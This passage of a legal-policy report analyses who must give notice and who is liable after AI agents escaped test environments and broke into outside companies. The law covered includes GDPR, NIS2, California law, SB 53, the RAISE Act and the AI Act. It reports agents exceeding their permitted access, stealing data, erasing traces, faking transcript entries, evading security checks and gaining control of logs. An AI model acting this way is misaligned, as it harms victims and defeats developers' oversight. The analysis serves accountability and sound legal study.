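Investigators also need to check the agent's instructions. A laboratory can compare the prompt in the transcript with the original task file, stored where agents can't reach it. It can look at staff logins, messages and changes to the agent's settings to find out whether a person intervened during the run. If the attacker is outside the laboratory, investigators would look for similar evidence in the hosting company's login records or the messaging account that sent the orders.

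METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked in its transcripts for the actions that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many of the transcripts had gaps, it believed it had only a little over 90% of what agents did there. But the agents could write to the board, and by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, they had administrator permissions on the system that ran it. METR thinks significant tampering was unlikely but could not exclude it. Before relying on a log, investigators should therefore check whether the agent could have changed it before they copied it.

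Evidence from outside the laboratory is especially valuable because it does not rely on the laboratory's own records. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September 2026, reconstructs the attack from public traces. The researchers report that the agents searched Slack, Hugging Face's internal messaging service, for information about their own evaluation, which supports the purpose given in OpenAI's transcripts. The researchers also report that the agents tried to remove traces of their work, so the public evidence may be incomplete.

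Nobody can compare everything in an incident of this size. Losey notes that OpenAI said its investigation involved more than seven billion logs. A practical approach is to check every action that matters to the conclusion, such as the first entry and each theft of data, and then a random sample of the rest.

### Causing, intending and being liable

Even a fully corroborated transcript does not establish who should be held responsible for an intrusion. A party causes an intrusion if it would not have happened without something that party did. Several parties can cause the same intrusion. Anthropic started the runs that led to its incidents, and the faulty connection in Irregular's environment let the agents out. Logs and configuration records are usually enough to show which parties caused an intrusion in this sense.

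Showing that a person intended an intrusion requires evidence of what they wanted. GTG-1002's operators intended to break in, but Anthropic, which supplied the model they used, did not. An agent's apparent knowledge does not show what a person knew. Even if Mythos 5 had recognised throughout that it was attacking a real company, Anthropic's employees might not have known.

Liability, or legal responsibility for the result, may require intention, carelessness or neither, depending on the law. The *Morris* ruling, for example, required an intention to gain access but not to cause the loss. Where carelessness is enough, the important evidence concerns decisions people made before the intrusion, such as whether anyone tested the internet connection or listed the permitted systems.

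Anthropic has disclosed one such decision. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and accept that some tasks are impossible, and one without. It chose the version without the exercises, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. A victim's lawyer could use that admission to argue that the company was careless, but it is not evidence that anyone there wanted the break-in.

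## Who must notify under data-breach and cybersecurity law

The main breach-notification laws don't clearly require an AI laboratory to tell anyone about a break-in it finds in its own transcripts, even though it may know more about the break-in than the victim does. These laws apply to the organisation that holds the data and contain almost nothing about whoever caused the breach. Any duty to report the data that Anthropic's models exposed therefore fell on the victims, at least two of which had noticed nothing. Laws written for AI developers add some duties, but this section covers the general laws first because they apply to nearly every victim.

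### California's law of 2002

In April 2002 an intruder broke into the Teale Data Center, which held personal information on 265,000 California state employees. That September California passed what Skinner, in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, calls the first state breach notification law. The California Legislature cited identity theft as the reason for the law in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002). Criminals were using stolen Social Security numbers to open credit card accounts and write bad cheques in other people's names. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had received 1,932 identity-theft cases in 2000, 108% more than the year before. Victims could limit the damage only if they found out and acted quickly.

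Under California's 2002 law, a business that owned or licensed personal data had to tell California residents if it knew or reasonably believed that an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted information. A business that only kept the data for someone else had to tell the owner immediately. Both duties fell on organisations that held the data. This made sense at the time because they knew whose data it was and usually how to contact them, and the only other party who knew of the theft was normally the thief.

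Unlike most intruders, a laboratory is easy to locate and has reasons to cooperate, and it may be the only party that knows about the breach. Under the statute, the data owner's duty begins on "discovery or notification" of the breach, and that notification could come from an outsider such as the laboratory. But the only outsider the statute requires to notify the owner is a business that keeps the data on the owner's behalf.

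Every US state now has a law of this kind, and the European Union also put the duty on the data holder.

### Who reports, to whom and by when

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data for a controller. A shop is the controller of its customer list, and the company that hosts the list is a processor. NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, covers the cybersecurity of important services such as energy, health care and cloud computing. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to tell investors about serious incidents, and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require reports to the national cybersecurity agency, CISA.

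| Law | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Controller | Data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor | Controller | A breach of the data it handles | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller | People affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
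| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors, mostly medium-sized or larger | National authority or incident response team | An incident with a significant impact on their services | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report one month after that notice |
| California Civil Code, section 1798.82 | Business that owns or licenses the data | Affected residents, with a copy to the Attorney General if there are more than 500 | Unauthorised acquisition of listed kinds of personal information | 30 calendar days from discovery or notification, and 15 more for the copy |
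| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Company that files US domestic securities reports | The public, through a filing | A cybersecurity incident it finds material | Four business days after that finding |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | Covered organisations in critical infrastructure | CISA | A substantial incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours from payment |

None of these rules gives a laboratory a general duty to tell a system's owner that the laboratory's agent has entered it. A laboratory does have the ordinary duties for data it holds. If its agents leak its users' images, as OpenAI's did, the laboratory itself must check whether those duties apply.

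Some time limits depend on harm to people and others on harm to a service or to investors, so one intrusion can require several notices or none.

**GDPR.** Under Article 33 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the response. Where possible, it must also give the approximate number of people and records involved. A victim whose database didn't log individual queries may have to get those numbers from the laboratory's transcripts. The controller can supply information in phases, so it can update its notice when a laboratory revises its account. A controller that had filed using Anthropic's July account would have needed to do this in September.

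Under NIS2, the early warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act. A victim that has just learned of a laboratory's mistake can't easily say, because the intrusion may be unlawful even if nobody meant harm. For cloud companies and some other digital services, a 2024 Commission regulation sets out when an incident is significant. One criterion is a successful and "suspectedly malicious" intrusion that could cause severe disruption. A company might argue that a misdirected test doesn't meet this criterion, but others don't depend on motive, such as the theft of trade secrets or a possible direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Because NIS2 is a directive, an organisation has to follow the national law that implements it.

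**US state laws.** California's breach-notification law covers a narrower range of information than the GDPR. The current text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists a person's name combined with items such as a Social Security number or medical information, and login details that would open an online account. A table of names and email addresses wouldn't qualify, though it would be personal data under the GDPR.

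California also requires "acquisition" of the data, whereas New York and Florida cover unauthorised access as well. An agent that only reads a row has probably acquired it in practice, because the row may end up in a transcript on the laboratory's computers. California exempts good-faith acquisition by an "employee or agent" of the breached business, but that phrase refers to somebody acting for the business, and a laboratory's AI agent was not doing so.

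California's 30-day limit took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025). The law originally required notice "without unreasonable delay". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446* (2025), an analysis of the bill that introduced the limit, found that this vague standard had let some organisations wait months or years. The Attorney General had received notices of more than 240 large breaches in the first half of 2025, many of them over a year after the intruder first got in. Businesses can still take longer if they need time to establish the scope of the breach and restore the system, or if the police need the delay.

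A fixed deadline should help when a company knows about a breach and delays telling people, but not when it hasn't discovered the breach.

Under Item 1.05, which the SEC adopted in 2023, the four-business-day deadline for publishing an incident unusually runs from the company's own conclusion that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must reach that conclusion without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The US Attorney General can approve a delay in publication for reasons of national security or public safety. Banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the item, arguing in part that early publication can help attackers.

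The rule covers incidents "on or conducted through" a company's systems, but only if they endanger those systems or the information on them. An attack that an agent launches from a laboratory's computers therefore falls outside the definition if it harms only outsiders, although the resulting lawsuits might be material to investors for other reasons. OpenAI's agents also attacked its own research network, and a similar attack on a listed laboratory could meet the definition.

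Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 and left CISA to write the detailed rule, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* on 10 November that the final rule had been at the White House for review since 1 October. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and other organisations can do so voluntarily.

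The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow it. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) expected CISA's June meetings to influence the final text. Organisations planning for CIRCIA can rely on the 72-hour and 24-hour limits, which are in the act itself, but the proposed list of covered organisations may change.

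### When an organisation becomes aware

The GDPR's 72-hour notification period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach, not when the intruder gets in or necessarily at the first alert. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that a controller is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data.

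In one of the EDPB's examples, which closely resembles a message from a laboratory, an outsider tells a controller that they have accidentally received a customer's data, and supplies evidence. The controller is then aware, because the evidence leaves no doubt. If the first message raises only a suspicion, the controller can investigate for a short time before the notification period begins, but it must start promptly. If it ignores a warning that proves correct, the authority may treat that as a failure to notify. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

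The detail in the laboratory's message therefore affects when the victim's notification deadline starts to run. A message with three database rows and the exact time of the query would normally make the victim aware of the breach as soon as the right person read it and recognised the data. A message saying that one of the laboratory's models "may have interacted with" the victim's systems would justify some checking before the victim counted as aware. The vaguer message gives the victim more time, but the people in the database wait longer to be told.

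A controller's time limit for reporting a breach can start before it knows who the intruder was. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before it learned that they were OpenAI's. If it already knew during that week that they had reached EU residents' personal data, the time limit started before it knew whose agents they were.

Attribution can still change the outcome, because a controller must assess the risk to people before deciding whether to notify. The EDPB's guidance lets it consider whether the data is in the hands of someone with unknown or malicious intentions. A criminal who copies a database may well use it for fraud, but fraud is less likely if the same rows are in a laboratory's restricted archive and the laboratory can show that nobody else had them. The controller should ask for evidence, such as access records and confirmation that the agent didn't upload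 the rows elsewhere, rather than rely on the laboratory's reputation.

Notification periods start at different points under the other laws. CIRCIA's will start when an organization reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred, which is probably a lower standard than the GDPR's reasonable certainty. California's starts when the organization discovers the breach or is notified of it. A listed company that receives a laboratory's message must assess whether the incident is material, and the four days begin only when the company decides that the incident is material.

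### A worked deadline

Suppose a laboratory's agent has read a company's customer database, which contains EU residents' names, addresses and order histories. At 10:00 on Monday 27 July 2026, the laboratory telephones the company's security officer and sends a few rows as proof. The security officer recognises them immediately. The company is based in the EU, is the controller, and can't show that the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

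The company becomes aware at 10:00 on Monday, and the 72-hour period ends at 11:00 on Thursday 30 July. The period starts at 11:00 on Monday because a 1971 EU regulation on counting legal periods, to which the EDPB refers, excludes the hour in which the event happens. It would be unwise to rely on the extra hour, and "without undue delay" means that the company shouldn't wait until Thursday if it is ready on Tuesday.

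If the company is only a processor that keeps the database for a retailer, it must tell the retailer without undue delay. It doesn't assess the risk first, because that is the retailer's job. If it calls the retailer at 15:00 on Tuesday 28 July, the retailer is in principle aware of the breach then, and its 72 hours, counted straight from the call, end at 15:00 on Friday 31 July.

| Assumption | 72 hours begin | Deadline by plain count |
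|---|---|---|
| Controller receives clear evidence | Monday 27 July, 10:00 | Thursday 30 July, 10:00 |
| Controller receives a vague warning and confirms the breach the next day | Tuesday 28 July, 16:00 | Friday 31 July, 16:00 |
| Processor receives clear evidence and tells the controller the next day | Tuesday 28 July, 15:00 | Friday 31 July, 15:00, for the controller |

The 29 hours between the two calls don't count against the retailer, but the processor may have to justify them. Many contracts require the processor to report within 24 or 48 hours. A 24-hour limit would have expired at 10:00 on Tuesday, five hours before the second call. If the database holds records for 40 retailers, the processor has to report to all 40. The laboratory can't easily tell the retailers itself, because it may not know which records belong to which retailer.

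A controller based outside the EU, but subject to the GDPR because it sells to people there, must report a breach to the authority in every country where affected people live, not just to one lead authority. This applies even if the controller has appointed a representative in one EU country, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Version 2 of Guidelines on personal data breach notification under GDPR*. A company with customers in 12 countries could therefore have to send 12 notices by the same deadline.

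Other deadlines could apply to the same database:

- If NIS2 applies and the incident is significant, the early warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday 28 July.
- If the company is listed in the US and finds the incident material on Monday, its filing is due on Friday 31 July.
- If the rows also contain the names and Social Security numbers of 600 Californians, those people must have notice by 26 August. The Attorney General's copy is due 15 days after they receive it, so by 10 September at the latest.

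Weekend hours count towards the GDPR limit. If a laboratory in San Francisco sends evidence to a company in Brussels at 17:00 on a Friday in July, the message arrives at 02:00 on Saturday, Brussels time. The company could argue that it wasn't aware of the breach until somebody opened the message, but this argument is weak if it has no way to receive urgent security reports at weekends, because it must have measures to detect breaches promptly. The laboratory can avoid the dispute by telephoning during the company's working day.

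### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The GDPR's 72-hour limit was still in force in November 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the package would extend the limit to 96 hours and introduce a common reporting template. In the worked example, the plain count would then end at 10:00 on Friday 31 July instead of Thursday.

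The change in threshold is more important. Currently, a controller must notify the authority unless a breach is unlikely to result in a risk. Under the proposal, it would have to notify the authority only if the breach was likely to result in a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling the people affected (LexBlog, 2025). Many intrusions by laboratories' agents could fall below that threshold. For example, a breach of a few hundred names and email addresses in a laboratory's archive may present some risk but probably not a high one, so the controller would no longer have to notify the authority.

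The case for the higher threshold is reasonable, since authorities receive many notices about trivial mistakes such as misdirected emails. In an incident involving an AI agent, however, each victim sees only its own part. An authority that received several small reports might notice that they described the same laboratory or faulty test environment, but only if victims were required to send them.

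White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and then had to negotiate with the Parliament and Commission. The Council also wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations must report, but no obligation had changed when Diario Sabemos published *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* on 3 November 2026.

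The package would also amend NIS2. The Commission wanted organisations to file incident reports under several laws through a single EU platform. According to Pisonero's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, a compromise discussed in June would instead give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an information point and let countries build their own compatible systems. Either arrangement could save a victim from reporting the same facts repeatedly, but would not extend the duty to report to the laboratory.

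### Whether copying the data makes the laboratory a controller

Even if the general laws don't name the laboratory, it might acquire a duty by holding the victim's data. The GDPR defines processing broadly, including retrieving and storing data. An agent that queries a database retrieves the rows, and a transcript stores them. There is a serious argument that the laboratory then becomes a controller of its copy, but this doesn't lead to the duty one might expect.

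A controller is a party that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. When the agent ran its query, nobody at the laboratory had decided to collect information about those people. A lawyer for the victims could reply that the laboratory chose to run the agent and keep its output, and that a company can't escape responsibility by letting software make the detailed choices. The laboratory's position becomes much weaker after its staff discover the rows. If they keep the transcript for an investigation, they have decided why and how to keep the data it contains.

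Article 33 concerns breaches of security that expose personal data. The intrusion exposed the victim's database, and the victim was its controller. The laboratory would have its own breach to report if somebody later stole its copy, or perhaps if its agents published the data. During the July attack on Hugging Face, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one. If those rows had contained personal data, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that Hugging Face alone was responsible for the second exposure.

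Article 14 of the GDPR may be a better basis for a duty. A controller that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must tell that person what data it holds, why it holds the data and where the data came from, normally within a month. The laboratory itself would therefore have to give notice. But the article exempts controllers when notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a laboratory with a list of usernames may have no way to contact their owners. Any notice would also go to the people whose data the laboratory obtained, not to the company with the vulnerable database.

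The GDPR's territorial scope is another obstacle. The regulation applies to a company outside the EU if it processes data in the context of an EU office's activities, offers goods or services to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there. The large laboratories sell to Europeans, but the processing has to relate to those sales. A security test in California that accidentally accesses a database doesn't easily meet these conditions.

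A similar argument under California's law has a similar flaw. A business that "maintains" personal information it doesn't own must notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach, and the laboratory now maintains such information. But the law defines a breach by reference to information the business maintains, and the laboratory had none of the victim's data until the agent took it. The duty would more naturally arise if the laboratory's copy leaked.

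This argument also gives laboratories that fear becoming controllers a reason to delete the rows at once, which would destroy the best evidence of what their agents took. It would be better to restrict access to the transcript, give the victim what it needs to work out who was affected, and agree on a deletion date.

### Whether tort law requires a warning

Tort law, which lets people sue for harm that others wrongfully cause, seems a more natural source of a duty to warn. People generally have no duty to rescue strangers, but someone who created the danger may have one. Under section 321 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a person who realises that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if the act was blameless. For example, a driver who accidentally knocks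 down a stop sign shouldn't just drive on.

A laboratory is in a similar position if its agent has left a remote-control script on a company's server. The laboratory created the danger, knows where it is, and could easily warn the company. The duty would apply even if the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, because it comes from what the laboratory learned afterwards.

The main weakness is the word "physical", because the usual results of a data breach are fraud, investigation costs and embarrassment. American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness when the parties have no contract. English courts are also reluctant unless the defendant had assumed some responsibility to the claimant. The duty to warn is strongest where an agent has interfered with something like a hospital's equipment or a factory's controls. A deleted account or an altered file falls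 in between, because courts disagree on whether data counts as property.

A claimant would also have to prove that the silence caused further harm. If the agent took the rows in January and nobody else ever used the opening it left, an earlier warning might have changed nothing. People who fear identity theft but haven't suffered it face a further difficulty in American federal courts, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm isn't enough on its own for a claim for damages.

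Tort law also works slowly. A court might decide years later that the laboratory should have called within a day, but until then the laboratory has no fixed deadline and no authority it can ask whether it has acted in time. The Cloud Security Alliance lists liability for autonomous agents among the legal questions that the Hugging Face intrusion left unresolved. A laboratory's lawyers should still take the argument seriously, because a judge may have little sympathy for a company that knew about an open back door and said nothing.

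### Whether a contract requires a warning

A contract can specify who must notify whom, how quickly and with what evidence. But an agent acting outside containment often reaches a company that has no contract with the agent's operator.

Most existing contracts don't include the owner of the server the agent entered. A laboratory and its outside evaluator may each require the other to report security incidents, but the server's owner normally can't enforce either promise. The laboratory may also promise its business customers prompt notice if their data leaks, but the server's owner isn't a customer. A cloud provider's terms may require the laboratory to report misuse of its account, but that report goes to the provider.

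OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face. A platform's terms typically forbid attacks on it, so an intrusion by a customer's agent could be a breach of contract as well as of security. But a ban on attacks doesn't require the customer to report one, and terms that require customers to report unauthorised use usually refer to the customer's own account.

Confidentiality clauses may slow a warning down. An evaluator might need a laboratory's permission to reveal that its model was involved, and the laboratory might need the evaluator's permission to share network logs. Before a test begins, the two could agree in their contract that either may immediately tell an affected third party when the access occurred, which addresses and accounts were involved, and what the agent took, even if everything else remains confidential. The contract could also name affected third parties as beneficiaries. English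 law allows an outsider to enforce a contract term intended for its benefit, even if the contract identifies it only as a member of a class, and American courts also recognise intended beneficiaries.

Laboratories have little commercial reason to offer that right to strangers. A customer, insurer or regulator with enough bargaining power would probably have to insist on it.

### How hacking law affects willingness to disclose

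A notice to a victim is also an admission that the laboratory's software entered the victim's computers without permission. The laboratory's lawyers will consider its exposure under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a criminal law that also lets some victims sue. One basis for a lawsuit is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. The notice may prompt an investigation that raises the victim's losses to that amount.

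The risk of a conviction over a genuine accident looks modest, because the prosecution has to prove intention. Britain's Computer Misuse Act similarly requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. Employees will find it harder to deny that knowledge once they have read the transcript. If they then let the agent continue, or use the credentials it found to log in to the victim's system and see how far the agent went, the new access is deliberate. The laboratory should work out the damage from its own records and leave any check of the victim's system to the victim.

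Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy protects people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, so it doesn't cover a laboratory whose agent takes a stranger's passwords to finish an unrelated exercise. The department also treats companies more leniently if they report their own offences, but they have to report to the department, not just apologise privately to the victim.

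Laws that protect companies for sharing security information only partly help. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share indicators of compromise under its rules, but it doesn't cover the intrusion that produced the information. Associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew the act for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Under a comparable provision in NIS2, notifying doesn't in itself increase an organisation's liability, but the provision covers reports under the directive, which don't include a laboratory's message to a stranger.

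Concealing a breach also carries legal risks. In 2016 two hackers took data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had the company pay them $100,000 through its programme for rewarding security researchers, and the hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing a federal investigation into Uber's security and of concealing a felony, and the court sentenced him to three years' probation.

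Sullivan was protecting a company that held the stolen data, and he took active steps to hide the theft. A laboratory that says nothing about its agent's accident hasn't done the same, because concealing a felony requires both a felony and an act of concealment. The laboratory would come closer to Sullivan's conduct if it deleted the transcripts, or gave a false answer to a victim who asked whether the traffic came from the laboratory.

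## What AI laws require after an incident, and proposals to extend them

California, New York and the European Union have incident-reporting rules written specifically for AI developers. Lawmakers wrote them with disasters in mind, such as mass casualties. The typical case of 2026 was much smaller. A laboratory's agent broke into an outside company during a test and read its data, and nobody was injured. A laboratory can argue that most of these rules don't apply to such a case, and none requires the laboratory to tell the company.

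### California's SB 53

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

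- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) without authorisation, and this kills or injures a person.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures a person.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

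A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. An agent's break-in is conduct of this kind, but reading one company's data would rarely cause damage on that scale.

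If a critical safety incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule does not cover every imminent danger. If an agent got into a hospital's network and could shut down equipment at any moment, there would be no critical safety incident until someone was hurt, unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

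Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the Hugging Face intrusion. They found that only the deception category might fit, and that each of its conditions was uncertain. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may just have used every available means to solve the task. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception probably didn't apply. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured.

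They wrote in July, before METR reported in August that some agents had faked entries in their transcripts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. Deception is therefore easier to argue now, but catastrophic risk is still doubtful. In a simpler case, Anthropic's agents reached the internet through a connection that Irregular had left open by mistake. If an agent does this without deceiving its developer, the developer does not have to report it under SB 53.

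The testing exclusion in California's AI law covers only deception in a test meant to elicit deception. If an agent in a hacking test caused a death, the developer would still have to report it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

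The law covers so little partly because the legislature narrowed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one change to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but doesn't consider the work finished.

Two other provisions could matter to a victim. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a laboratory promised in its framework to notify any organisation its agents broke into, the state could enforce that promise. The law also protects safety employees who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An employee who warned the hacked company directly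 would have to rely on other laws for protection, because the company isn't on that list.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with California's law and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The final act does not require third-party audits and sets lower fines than the original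 proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The amendments also removed a category that might have covered the incidents of 2026. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 included cases where a model acted autonomously without a user's request, but only if the incident was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final act and Illinois's SB 315 both use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the uncertainty about the Hugging Face intrusion is the same in all three states.

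If both laws had been in force in July and had clearly covered that intrusion, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 23 July and to California by 4 August, counting from 20 July, when the two companies matched their evidence. The report can be very short, as both states ask for the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's act has no private right of action, so Hugging Face couldn't have sued OpenAI under it for failing to report.

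### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, "without undue delay". The act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
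- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the incident might qualify as serious if the agent read customers' names and addresses, even though nobody was injured. The laboratory would have a better argument that the incident wasn't serious if the agent read only source code.

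The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines that start when the developer learns its model was involved. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the act.

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
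| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

OpenAI has signed the whole Code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The five-day deadline fits a break-in best because it doesn't depend on injury, although a developer could argue that reading a few rows of a database isn't a serious breach.

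Article 73 is a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Their providers must normally tell a national authority within 15 days of learning of a serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. An agent taking a hacking test isn't a high-risk system in this sense. The EU has also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027, so Article 73 has little practical effect for now.

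### Whether the EU's research exemption covers these tests

Before deciding whether an incident is serious, a regulator has to decide whether the AI Act applies to the test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that this exemption probably puts the intrusion outside the reporting rules. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, agrees that the act doesn't apply to testing. In a Euronews interview relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

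The Commission disagrees, at least in part. An official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the act during testing, but can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this didn't provide enough legal certainty.

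The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody meant to test an agent on Hugging Face. The Commission has a better argument in recital 97, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the act. The recital suggests that purely internal use of a model doesn't place it on the market if the use isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. An agent that reads strangers' personal data does affect their rights. However, recitals aren't binding, and this one doesn't mention escaped agents.

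The argument also depends on which model was involved. The main model in the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never released, so the case for exempting it is strongest. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents ran code on a Hugging Face machine and exposed private data, was already on sale. If OpenAI was selling it in the EU by then, testing it no longer counted as testing before market placement, though OpenAI could still argue that it was testing a different version with weaker safeguards. A total exemption for escaped agents would be strange in a law that requires developers to manage the risk of losing control of their models, but Scannell may be right that its drafters didn't foresee this problem.

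Applied to an agent that breaks into a company during a test, reads data and injures nobody, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Does the laboratory have to report? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Department of Financial Services |
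| AI Act, Article 55 | Arguably, if the data was personal or the harm was serious, and the research exemption doesn't apply | AI Office |
| Code of Practice | Probably, if the developer has signed it and the breach was serious, though the exemption is still disputed | AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | National authority |

### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer the state can penalise. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers, Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web.

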